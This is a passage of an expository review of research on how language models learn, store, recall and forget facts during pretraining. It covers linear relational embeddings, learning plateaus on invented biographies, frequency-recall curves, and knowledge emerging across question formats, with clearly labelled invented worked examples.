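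The result is also weaker outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality in OLMo-7B was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the counts miss relevant text. For example, a text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history", the subject in one of their pairs.

### Working back from the map to the training text

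If frequency and LRE quality are correlated, it might be possible to estimate how often a name appeared in the training data from the model alone. Merullo and colleagues tried this with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. One version used the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer. The other also used faithfulness, causality and related LRE measures. They trained on all relations but one, tested on the one left out, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

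With the LRE measures, about 70% of the predictions for objects in OLMo-7B were successes. The typical error was a factor of about 8, against about 67 without them. The researchers then trained the forest on one model and tested it on another:

| Information used | Objects, tested on GPT-J | Objects, tested on OLMo-7B | Pairs, tested on GPT-J | Pairs, tested on OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE measures | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
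| Probabilities and accuracy | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Always guessing the average | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The method could help outsiders learn about the training text of open-weight models. It does not help much with establishing causation, though Merullo and colleagues offer it partly for that purpose, because LRE scores could predict frequency simply because both depend on something else.

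Of the counts, co-occurrence tracked causality best across relations, but the columns for pairs show that the forest did no better than guessing the average for individual pairs in OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pair counts lie close together, which makes the average hard to beat. Even so, a useful measure of a relation as a whole can be a poor guide to any one pair within it. When the forest estimated how often "Princess Diana" appeared in GPT-J's training text, it predicted 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry, though the true count was 27,094 in both cases.

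### Where the map and the answers disagree

For most relations, causality and accuracy rise and fall together. In the finished OLMo-7B, causality and five-shot accuracy were within 11% of each other on average. The exceptions are more useful for understanding what an LRE measures.

Stars and constellations are the clearest case of a model answering correctly without a good map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Of the 24 relations, only this one and the one between products and the companies that make them had accuracy far above causality, and both are rare in the training text. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model finds these answers. GPT-J could likewise name some CEOs, although no linear method worked for them. A researcher who used causality to estimate how many constellations a checkpoint knew would badly underestimate the number.

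For foods and their countries of origin, by contrast, causality was 65% at some point in training when five-shot accuracy was only 42% (the paper does not give the checkpoint). The gap closed with further training. Merullo and colleagues write that causality "increases first in some cases", but this is the only such case for which they give figures.

The 65% causality score counts successful edits and the 42% accuracy score counts correct answers, so the difference between them is not the share of facts the model had stored but could not state. Whether the gap is evidence of stored facts at all depends on what the edits were meant to produce.

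### Which object does an edit aim at?

In the causality test of Hernandez and colleagues, the target is the model's own answer. An edit meant to make the model treat France like Australia succeeds if the model's top answer for France's capital becomes the answer it gives for Australia's. Since they kept only correct answers, the model's answer for Australia was always Canberra, and they didn't need to distinguish the model's answer from the true one.

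With wrong answers the two come apart. Here is an invented checkpoint that knows one capital in four:

| Subject | True capital | Checkpoint's answer | LRE's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| France | Paris | London | London |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Brazil | Brasília | Rio de Janeiro | Rio de Janeiro |

The LRE has a faithfulness of 1.00, because it reproduces every answer, including the three wrong ones. Suppose that editing any country's hidden state towards any other's makes the model give the answer it gives for the other country. Four countries allow twelve such edits. If the target is the checkpoint's own answer, all twelve succeed and causality is 1.00. If the target is the true capital, the same twelve edits on the same model give a causality of 0.25, because only the three towards Japan succeed.

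Merullo and colleagues describe the target as "the output of a different example from the relation" and refer readers to Hernandez and colleagues for the details. This suggests that the target is the model's own answer, but not conclusively, because "output" could also mean the object listed in the dataset, and the difference didn't matter with the earlier filter.

Merullo and colleagues say that they dropped the filter for the eight examples used to compute an LRE, but they do not say whether they also dropped it for the subjects used to test the LRE. It is also unclear what their ordinary causality score counts as a success. In the part about predicting frequency, they introduce a stricter score, "hard causality", which counts only edits that make the target the model's top answer. Hernandez and colleagues had defined ordinary causality the same way, so the ordinary score in the later paper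 appears to be more lenient and might count an edit as a success even when the target does not become the top answer.

The 65% for foods means something different in each case:

| What the study scored | What 65% would mean |
|---|---|
| Edits towards the model's own answers, right or wrong | The map can steer the model between answers, many of which may be false |
| Edits towards the true objects | Edits bring out or favour true objects more often than questions do |
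| Edits among correctly answered subjects only | The map works fairly well for foods that the model already gets right |

Edits would give some support to the idea that the checkpoint stored more facts than it could output only if they targeted the true objects. Even then, a lenient score would limit that support, because the true object might have gained some probability without becoming the answer. The most natural reading of the two papers is that the target is the model's own answer, in which case the gap is no evidence of hidden facts.

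### A map for the relation and a fact about France

If the edits work, an LRE computed from wrong answers shows that the model has a mechanism linking countries to cities. Changing the hidden state over a country's name in the directions given by the matrix changes which city the model names. Accuracy alone could not have revealed this mechanism in an early checkpoint, but the mechanism belongs to the relation as a whole rather than to any particular country.

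The LRE estimates the output as $\beta W s + b$, with the same $W$ and $b$ for every country, so getting Paris for France also depends on $s$, the hidden state over "France". At an early checkpoint, this state might be so close to the one over "Britain" that the map turns both into London. By a later checkpoint, the state over "France" might have moved away, so that the map turns it into Paris. $W$ and $b$ could be identical at the two checkpoints. In that case, the early checkpoint already had the map from countries to capitals but, at least by this test, held nothing that linked France in particular with Paris.

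This is also why a good LRE does not show which of the three kinds of partial knowledge a model has about France. The LRE for capitals could work well on other countries whichever kind applies, so a researcher has to test France itself. One way is to compute the LRE from eight other countries, apply it to the hidden state over "France", and measure the probability it gives to Paris. Merullo and colleagues did calculate the probability that the LRE gives to the correct answer, but they used it to predict word frequencies and did not report how often it was high for questions that the model got wrong.

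Even a high number would need careful interpretation. If these maps pick out broad properties of countries, an LRE might favour Paris because the hidden state over "France" contains a general association with Paris. That association could come from text about museums and fashion as easily as from text about government. It would be a weaker kind of knowledge than knowing that Paris is the capital.

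### When to keep the filter

Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know how a model produces the answers it gets right, so it made sense to filter out the questions it gets wrong. Filtering also removes any doubt about the target of an edit, and it still left thousands of facts to study in GPT-J.

Testing only on questions the model answers correctly is harder to justify when comparing checkpoints, because each checkpoint gets a different test set. It also misses facts that a checkpoint stores but cannot produce as answers, even if there are many.

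Without the filter, an average over all subjects mixes very different failures. If the question is the capital of France, a model is wrong whether it answers "London", answers "the", or ranks Lyon just above Paris. Researchers could keep every subject and report scores separately for correct answers, wrong answers of the right kind (here, cities), and answers of the wrong kind. They would also need to say whether each edit aimed at the model's answer or the true one. For the foods, that would show whether the edits behind the 65% produced true countries of origin or just other countries.

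## What happens between first seeing a fact and answering about it?

A checkpoint could have a working mechanism for looking up a country's capital without having stored any link between France and Paris. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found something much like this in small models trained on invented biographies. The models learned how to look up a fact by a person's name before they learned the facts.

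### Training on people who don't exist

With natural text, it is hard to know how often a model has seen a fact, or whether it could have inferred the answer from other information. Training on facts about invented people avoids both problems. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program picks the values at random, so a person's university gives no hint about their birthplace.

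Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. Whenever a person appears in training, the program picks one template per attribute, fills in the details and shuffles the sentences. It holds back five of the 25 for testing, a different five for each person, so a model can't succeed by repeating a sentence it has seen. The name always comes before the answer, so after "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model must have stored something about Zhu to give "Shanghai" a high probability.

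A model that knows nothing about Zhu can still learn the list of 800 possible cities. The best it can do is to give each one a probability of 1/800, and its loss is then

$$-\ln\frac{1}{800} = \ln 800 \approx 6.7$$

The same calculation gives about 4.6 for the 100 degree subjects. Zucchet and colleagues average these values over the six attributes and call the result the no-knowledge baseline. If a model's loss on the held-back sentences falls below this baseline, it must have learned something about particular people.

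Their main model has eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. Its loss goes through three phases:

1. Very early in training, the model learns which answers are possible, such as cities after "is a native of", and the loss drops to the baseline.
2. The loss stays at the baseline, sometimes for a long time, and the model gets almost no attributes right.
3. The loss drops below the baseline as the model learns more and more facts about individuals.

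The same pattern appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and even in a recurrent network, which carries information through the text without attention.

### What changes while the loss stands still

The model's attention changes during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasts until the model has formed the last step in the process Geva and colleagues traced, where attention extracts the answer from the hidden state at the name.

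They reason from the fact that training corrects weights by tracing each error back along the connections that produced the prediction. If the model predicts Zhu's birthplace without paying attention to his name, most of the correction goes to weights that process the other words, and little of it affects how the model processes "James Frida Zhu". Once attention links the answer to the name, the correction reaches the weights that could store the fact.

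To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies along the way. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but at every layer they replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved copy reading the same text. An attention pattern determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. The new model still had to learn everything else from scratch. It learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau, and it showed no plateau at all when the copy came from after the reference model's plateau had ended.

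Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. The reference model was then learning which answers go with which attribute, so it attended to words like "native of" and largely ignored the name. Attention from the answer's position to the name rose throughout the plateau that followed. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but combined with the results of swapping attention patterns, it is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck.

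### Why more people mean a longer plateau

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Suppose every training step contains 100 biographies. In a population of 10,000, each person appears about once every 100 steps; in a population of 20,000, about once every 200. A model can't learn from one biography that Zhu always goes with Shanghai, because the pattern only appears when he comes up again. If the model needs a certain number of repeat appearances before it starts using names, doubling the population doubles the length of the plateau.

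Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the borrowed attention patterns removed the plateau without making anyone appear more often. Both findings make sense if the model needs repeat appearances mainly to form the link between answers and names. Seeing a few very common people repeatedly could then be enough to form that link for everyone else.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others. They gave the person in position $i$ on the list a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone is equally likely to appear when $\alpha = 0$, and larger values make people near the top more common. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. However, people near the bottom then appear less often, so the model takes longer to learn about them after the plateau. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave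 better results than any fixed mixture they tried.

Some facts also appear much more often than others in natural text, so a model might learn a way to recall common facts and later use it for rare ones. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that very common relations can have a good LRE early in training, although neither study tested the connection.

### Confident answers about strangers

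During the plateau, the model spreads its probability over all the cities in much the same way whether or not a person appeared in its training text. As soon as it starts to learn facts about individuals, it also makes confident predictions about people who weren't in the text, though it is less confident about them than about people who were.

A likely reason is that the model can't learn to predict confidently from "James Frida Zhu" without changing its predictions for other names. For an unseen person named James Frida Lee, it might assign a probability of 0.30 to Cairo and 0.0001 to his true birthplace. The loss would be 9.2, worse than the 6.7 from spreading its guesses evenly.

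A confident answer from an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the model has stored a fact, or that it has stored the correct fact more weakly than a wrong one. A model might answer "London" for the capital of France with probability 0.60 only because it has begun to use country names but has not yet learned about France.

### Which comes first, the fact or the answer?

In this experiment, the model learned to use names to find facts before it learned the facts themselves, which is close to the reverse of storing facts first and being able to answer later. As it learned the facts, its ability to complete sentences about them improved. The experiment shows no sign that facts built up in the weights during the plateau and became available once attention could retrieve them.

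The experiment doesn't quite rule out stored facts that the model couldn't yet use. Loss at the baseline shows that facts about individuals weren't improving the predictions, but the weights could still have contained some. A more direct test would put attention patterns from after the plateau into a plateau checkpoint and measure the loss before any further training. An immediate drop would show that the checkpoint already held facts it couldn't use. Zucchet and colleagues did swap patterns partway through some runs, but to measure how well the model learned afterwards. Their argument about errors makes a large number of hidden facts unlikely, since little of the correction could reach the name.

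Sentence completion is also only one way to test whether a model knows a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026, *The Future of Facts*) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Those models had already finished their main training, so they presumably had a route for recall before fine-tuning began. The two results are compatible because one concerns whether the fact or the route is learned first, and the other concerns which question formats work first.

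### Adding facts to a real training run

Work on natural text had begun a year earlier. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training OLMo checkpoints on normal text, adding passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase, and others appeared only once. At every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some of these sentences repeated a passage, some rephrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences from it.

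After each appearance, the log probability of the right phrase jumped, and then it sank again as training continued on other text. The peak came some steps after the appearance because the training algorithm averages its corrections over many steps, so Chang and colleagues looked for it within a window of 50 steps. They called the size of the jump effectivity. Retainability is the share of the total gain that is left $t$ steps after the last peak:

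$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the correct phrase, and "before" means before the model first saw the passage. If one appearance of the passage raises $\ell$ from −9.0 to −8.5 and it then falls to −8.9, effectivity is 0.5 and retainability is 0.2.

A single mention of a fact does little to help a model answer correctly. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.0001 and needs 0.30 to rank first. Its log probability has to rise by 8.0. If each mention added 0.5 (an invented figure), a model that forgot nothing would need 16 mentions, and one that forgot most of each gain would need many more. If each gain faded before the next mention, the gains would not accumulate. Chang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why models do so badly on rare facts.

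They also found that effectivity was no higher after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, though it was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. So a model doesn't seem to learn more from each mention of a fact late in training than it did earlier, but it has seen more mentions. Even 170 billion tokens is a lot of text, though, and an equivalent of the plateau could have ended long before then. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint did behave much less steadily than its later ones, so Chang and colleagues suggested that models need a certain amount of training before they can learn facts stably, and that smaller models need more.

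Forgetting was faster when the passages were repeated word for word than when they were paraphrased. Exact repeats produced bigger jumps in log probability, but by the end of the run both methods had raised it by a similar amount. Larger training batches slowed forgetting.

This is the best support so far for one version of the idea that models hold facts before they can answer. After a few mentions of a fact, the model gives the right phrase a higher probability than before, although the phrase may still rank far below the most probable one. If we measure storage by log probability, the model has stored something about the fact. But the probability is still too low for the model to answer correctly, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it has stored the complete fact and would give it if asked a different question.

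### Following real names through Wikipedia

Invented passages show what a single mention does, but real facts appear in many forms. A text may refer to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. A search for the exact name misses some mentions and wrongly includes others.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in all of English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's own links, a program that identifies names, and another that works out what words like "the team" refer to. They then trained 12 models on the text without showing them the labels. The models had 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters, and the team saved about 4,000 checkpoints. Researchers can use the labels to find every training step where the text mentioned a particular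 subject, such as the Buffalo Bills.

They tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as right if the model correctly completed at least one sentence about it. They counted a fact as learned if it went from wrong to right between one test and the next, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

Facts that appeared often in an interval were more likely to be learned in that interval, as one would expect. They were also more likely to be forgotten. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, 5.2% were forgotten, while the model managed to learn 8% of those that appeared only one to ten times. That seems to suggest that frequent facts are less secure, but a model can only forget what it knows. The percentages appear to be shares of all facts in a group, whether the model knew them or not. Here is an invented case:

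| Group of 100 facts | Known at the start | Forgotten | Share of all facts | Share of known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 60 | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| Rare | 5 | 2 | 2% | 40% |

The frequent facts show three times as much forgetting, but each one the model knew is only a quarter as likely to be forgotten. The result of Gottesman and colleagues therefore shows that a model can forget facts even when they are repeated often, but we would need to know how many facts the model knew at the start of each interval to conclude that frequency makes them easier to forget.

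An accuracy curve shows only the net change in correct answers. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) expresses the change in accuracy as the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A rise from 40% to 43% could mean that a model gained correct answers to 3% of the questions and lost none, or that it gained 15% and lost 12%.

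The labels also made it possible to check whether it matters how the text names things. For facts that came up more than 1,000 times, the model did better when more of the mentions explicitly named both things the fact connects, for example with "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president" or "he". This difference was smaller for less frequent facts. For the rarest facts, every mention was explicit, so explicitness couldn't explain which ones the model learned. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing vague mentions with explicit names and retraining to see whether learning improves.

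Timing varied between relations. The model learned most facts about which country something belongs to in the last 20,000 steps, while its learning of facts about religion peaked one interval earlier. Overall, it also learned the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

### How well does frequency predict recall?

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, examine how the chance of a correct answer rises with the number of times a fact is mentioned in the training data. They don't try to decide when a model has learned a fact, because it may answer correctly and later get the same question wrong, and it can make an educated guess from related facts. They trained eight models of four designs on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them at 42 points during training. In the test, the model scored a sentence for each possible answer,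 such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the highest-scoring sentence counted as its choice.

The finished models correctly answered between 79% and 89% of questions about facts that had appeared at least 1,024 times in training. On rarer facts, they got between 26% and 33% right, and the larger version of each design always beat the smaller one, so extra size helped mainly with rare facts. When the researchers grouped facts by how often they had appeared so far, accuracy within the rarer groups settled fairly early. After that, most of a model's progress on these facts came from their appearing more often.

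They also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after $x$ mentions:

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that a model learns more from each mention. The best model, a Llama design with 360 million parameters, had an $\alpha$ of 0.120. For this model, the curve gives 12% for facts with no counted mentions, 34% after ten mentions and 49% after 100. There is no point at which a fact suddenly becomes known. At 1,000 mentions the curve gives only 62%, far below the 85% that the model achieved on facts with at least 1,024 mentions. The curve is useful for comparing models, but it is too flat to predict how well they know common facts.

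In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied RoBERTa, tracked a much larger model over a longer period. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and improved little after that.

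This seems early compared with RoBERTa, which took more than half of its training to approach its best scores on facts. But the share of training completed is a poor measure of how much text a model has seen. By step 50,000, OLMo had seen 209 billion tokens, 58 times the whole Wikipedia text used by Gottesman and colleagues.

A fact's frequency hardly predicted whether the model could recall it after 20 or 41 billion tokens of training. The correlation between log frequency and the chance of recall was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens and 0.93 at the end of training. Merullo and colleagues found good LREs for common relations at 41 billion tokens, so the maps may have formed before recall of individual facts came to depend on frequency. That would be the same order as in the invented biographies. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different facts, prompts and measures.

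Frequency is also less useful for predicting individual facts than a correlation of 0.93 suggests. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model got about 80% of the English questions right, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well.

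In other languages, the model correctly answered hundreds of questions whose subject and object rarely appeared together in that language. The researchers think it learned the facts in English and carried them over. The evidence is fairly good, since the hidden states for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts the model got wrong. Some of the correct answers may still be lucky guesses, because many of the questions are about relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Where facts do carry over, counting how often the subject and object appear together in one language understates how much the model has read about them.

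### What improves later

How often something appears in the whole training text does not show when people were writing about it. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. They measured how much the loss on a question and its correct answer varied between these models, relative to the average loss. They then followed questions with low and high variation through the training of six other models, including Pythia and OLMo.

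Early in training, scores on the two groups of questions were about equal. By the end, scores were higher on the questions with high variation in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. One might have expected the opposite, since knowledge that is common every year should be easier to learn.

Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. It shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for average loss, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well the yearly models could pick out the correct answer. On tests of school science and academic knowledge, the gap remained larger, at 6.9 points after the first adjustment. These are multiple-choice questions, many of which require reasoning, and variation between years doesn't measure frequency. The study is a good reason not to assume that all knowledge improves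 at the same pace, but it doesn't show when a model learns a fact such as a capital.

### When the loss improves and recall gets worse

Training can also make a model forget facts while the loss keeps falling. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three finished models on recent versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. After each pass through the text, they asked ten questions about each of 100 people and places. They called a person or place acquired when its score rose to 60% or more, and forgotten when the score fell back below 60%.

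Many people and places went back and forth between the two. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 100 main pages for 100 passes. Its recall peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23% and stayed there. The loss kept falling before levelling off. Recall can fall while the loss is still falling because the loss averages over every token on a page, and most of those tokens are unrelated to the facts in the questions.

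Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the model overwrites what it has learned, but at least part of the drop could have another explanation. The model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell, from 50% to below 30% within ten passes. It had originally been trained to follow instructions, and training on plain Wikipedia text may have damaged its ability to answer questions of any kind, so some of the "forgotten" facts could still have been in the weights.

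The training method also limits how far the results apply to ordinary training. Mousavi and colleagues adjusted only two sets of attention weights and left the MLPs unchanged, although much of the evidence on recall in models of this type suggests that the MLPs store the facts.

Zucchet and colleagues observed forgetting more clearly by taking a model that had learned facts about one set of people and training it on new people. The model lost much of the old information within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention showed similar forgetting, so the likely cause is that new facts overwrite old ones in the MLPs. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent it.

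So a model may keep its route for recall and still lose the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats false answers after fine-tuning as a result of forgetting. It measures forgetting by setting aside facts that the model knew well beforehand and checking whether the model still knows them after learning new ones.

### Never learned, lost or too weak

Changing the country in the question, as with France and Peru, can separate a missing fact from a weak one. A series of checkpoints can also reveal facts that the model has learned and lost. The probabilities of the right answers in this example are invented:

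| Capital | Early | Middle | Late | Late, when asked about other countries | Late answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vientiane (Laos) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Bangkok |
| Canberra (Australia) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Sydney |
| Ottawa (Canada) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.02 | Toronto |

By this test, the model never learned that Vientiane is the capital of Laos, because the word "Laos" never made Vientiane more likely. It learned Canberra and then lost it, assuming 0.46 was enough to make Canberra the top answer at the middle checkpoint. Ottawa is still not likely enough to be the model's answer, but the model clearly connects it with Canada.

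A single checkpoint can't show why a model gets a fact wrong, which is a problem for *Autolearn* (2026). It sorts facts by how often a model gets them right before fine-tuning, and treats a score near zero as a sign that the fact was absent from the original training. The fact may have been absent, but the model could also have learned it and lost it, or favour it too weakly to give it as an answer.

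When a model has stored a fact only just strongly enough to answer correctly, its answers should switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to another. There is some evidence that such facts are less secure. Gottesman and colleagues gave a fully trained model false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer if its answers to that question had often switched between right and wrong during training.

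The jumps that Chang and colleagues measured came within 50 steps of a mention, while public checkpoints are often 1,000 steps apart. If a model learns and then loses a fact between two checkpoints, it will look as if it never learned the fact. A fact can also seem lost on one test but not on another. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on unrelated facts, the models soon stopped producing the earlier ones but could still confirm many of them.

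## Can a model answer one form of a question and fail another?

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that knows a fact in one question format also knows it in others. They asked OLMo-3-7B for the same facts in six formats at 105 checkpoints across its training run and recorded when it first got each fact right in each format. In about half of the cases they tested, a fact that worked in one format failed in at least one other format the model could handle. If the model kept each fact in one place, like a database, the fact should have worked in all of them.

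### Six ways to ask for Paris

The 230 facts cover five relations, with 46 facts each: countries and their capitals, countries and their official languages, landmarks and their countries, companies and their headquarters, and people and the instruments they play. Elhelo and colleagues wrote ten wordings for each relation in each format. In multiple choice, they also moved the right answer through all four positions, so a model that always picked the first option would score no better than chance. A hundred of the checkpoints are from the main stage of training, spaced about 14,000 steps apart. Two are from the ends of two later stages, and three are from the training that turned the model into an assistant.

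A fact has emerged in a format once the model gives the right answer enough probability. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer's first token, averaged over the wordings, and $c$ the probability that guessing would give it. The condition is

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c} > 0.6$$

The format itself has emerged at the first checkpoint where at least 25% of the facts meet this condition.

| Format | Example | $c$ | $p$ must exceed | Format emerged |
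|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 0 | 0.60 | Step 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap at the end | 0 | 0.60 | Step 70,000 |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 0 | 0.60 | Step 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered options | 0.25 | 0.70 | Step 99,000 |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", with two options | 0.50 | 0.80 | Step 868,000 |
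| True/false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | 0.50 | 0.80 | Last stage of pretraining |

In the first three formats the model has to produce the answer (generation), and in the last three it only has to judge answers it is given (discrimination). OLMo-3-7B learned the generation formats first, the reverse of the order that Davidson and colleagues found. Their models presumably already knew how to handle a true/false question, while OLMo-3-7B had to learn the formats along with the facts.

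### When should a fact work in a second format?

Write $E(f,t)$ for the step at which fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, and $E(\cdot,t)$ for the step at which the format emerges. $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest step at which the fact emerges in any other format. If all formats draw on the same store, then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

Once a model can use a fact in one format and can handle a new format, it should be able to use the fact there too. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence.

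As an invented example, suppose Paris first emerges in completion at step 85,000. Multiple choice emerges at step 99,000, so the formula predicts that Paris will emerge in multiple choice by then. The prediction fails if Paris emerges there later or never. Open questions emerge at step 85,000, so Paris has to emerge there by that step. Completion can't test the prediction for this fact, because the fact emerged there first.

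Elhelo and colleagues excluded 349 of the 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format. In 174 of these, the format was the one in which the fact first emerged. In the other 175, the fact missed its predicted step, but by then the model had stopped retrieving it in every other format or had become worse at the format as a whole. Excluding these 175 favours the idea of a shared store, since counting them as misses would have raised the failure rate to about 55%.

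Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% missed the predicted step. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, 50.3% did. The smaller model's rate stayed around 50% with a looser threshold of 0.4 or a stricter one of 0.8. The larger model's rate fell to 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8, though the stricter threshold left only about two-thirds as many pairs.

A model's failure to answer a question about a fact in one format is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a format counts as emerged when the model can answer correctly in it for only a quarter of the facts. If the model can answer multiple-choice questions for 25% of facts at step 99,000 and for 70% much later, it will start answering correctly about many facts only later, just because it is still getting better at multiple choice. It could have stored a single copy of each of those facts long before.

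### Recognising Paris is easier than producing it

The direction matters a lot. Facts that had emerged in completion also emerged on time in the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the format. For facts that had emerged in open questions, the range was 45% to 84%. For either kind of multiple choice, it was only 3% to 42%, not counting emergence in true/false. Facts from all the other formats often emerged on time in true/false, probably because that format emerged so late that the model had had plenty of time to learn them.

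Elhelo and colleagues suggest that a model needs less knowledge of a fact to choose the right answer from a list than to generate it. Their example question about the capital of France offers Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia. They drew the wrong options at random from the other answers in the dataset, so a vague association between France and Paris is enough to choose correctly. To complete a sentence with the answer, the model must also rank Paris above words such as "Lyon", "London" and "the".

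A multiple-choice test can require even less than that, because language models often score well when they see the answer options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) finds no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests, and examines whether they favour certain options or compare the options with one another. Choosing the wrong answers at random makes it harder to score well this way, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a famous city.

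Many of the misses could therefore come from facts that the model has stored strongly enough to recognise but too weakly to produce. The model would not need a separate copy of each fact for each question format to show this pattern.

### Learning to pick an option

An early checkpoint can also fail a multiple-choice question about a fact it has stored. If the options are lettered, the model has to identify the correct answer and then output its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding.

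Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, compare this format with one that needs no letters. In the cloze version, the model sees only the question, such as what the Earth's core mainly consists of. The researchers then calculate the probability of each possible answer (basalt, iron, magma or quartz) and take the highest. Some answers are unlikely whatever the question, so for some tests they divide by the answer's probability when the question is missing:

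$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{no question})}$$

This corrects for much the same thing as replacing France with Peru in a prompt.

Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout training on MMLU, a 57-subject test. On questions with lettered options, the model stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while its scores on cloze questions, which have no lettered options, were already above chance. Later, the cloze scores levelled off and the lettered scores kept rising and overtook them. The gap can be large in strong finished models, such as Llama 3 70B, which scored 93.7% on a science test with letters and 69.0% without them. A researcher who used only lettered questions would therefore conclude that the early checkpoints stored no knowledge, though cloze questions alone would underestimate the later checkpoints.

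Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated symbol binding with a test that requires no stored facts. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. When there were no options, all their models could name the colour without mistakes. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 0724 7B, a later release in the same series, on the lettered version. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000. If the batches were the same size as in the OLMo model that Liu and colleagues followed through 12 languages, the rise came between about 335 and 420 billion tokens, which fits well with what Gu and colleagues saw.

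At steps 100,000 and 200,000, the model usually ranked the right letter first among the four, but the letters' scores were close together and moved apart only with further training. Elhelo and colleagues require a probability above 0.70 for the right option, so a checkpoint could pick the right option every time and still not meet their condition.

In the fully trained models, Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the choice of letter mostly to attention, and only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably. The important layers were largely the same for questions about colours, common-sense questions and MMLU. Choosing the letter therefore looks like a skill that the model learns once and applies to all kinds of questions.

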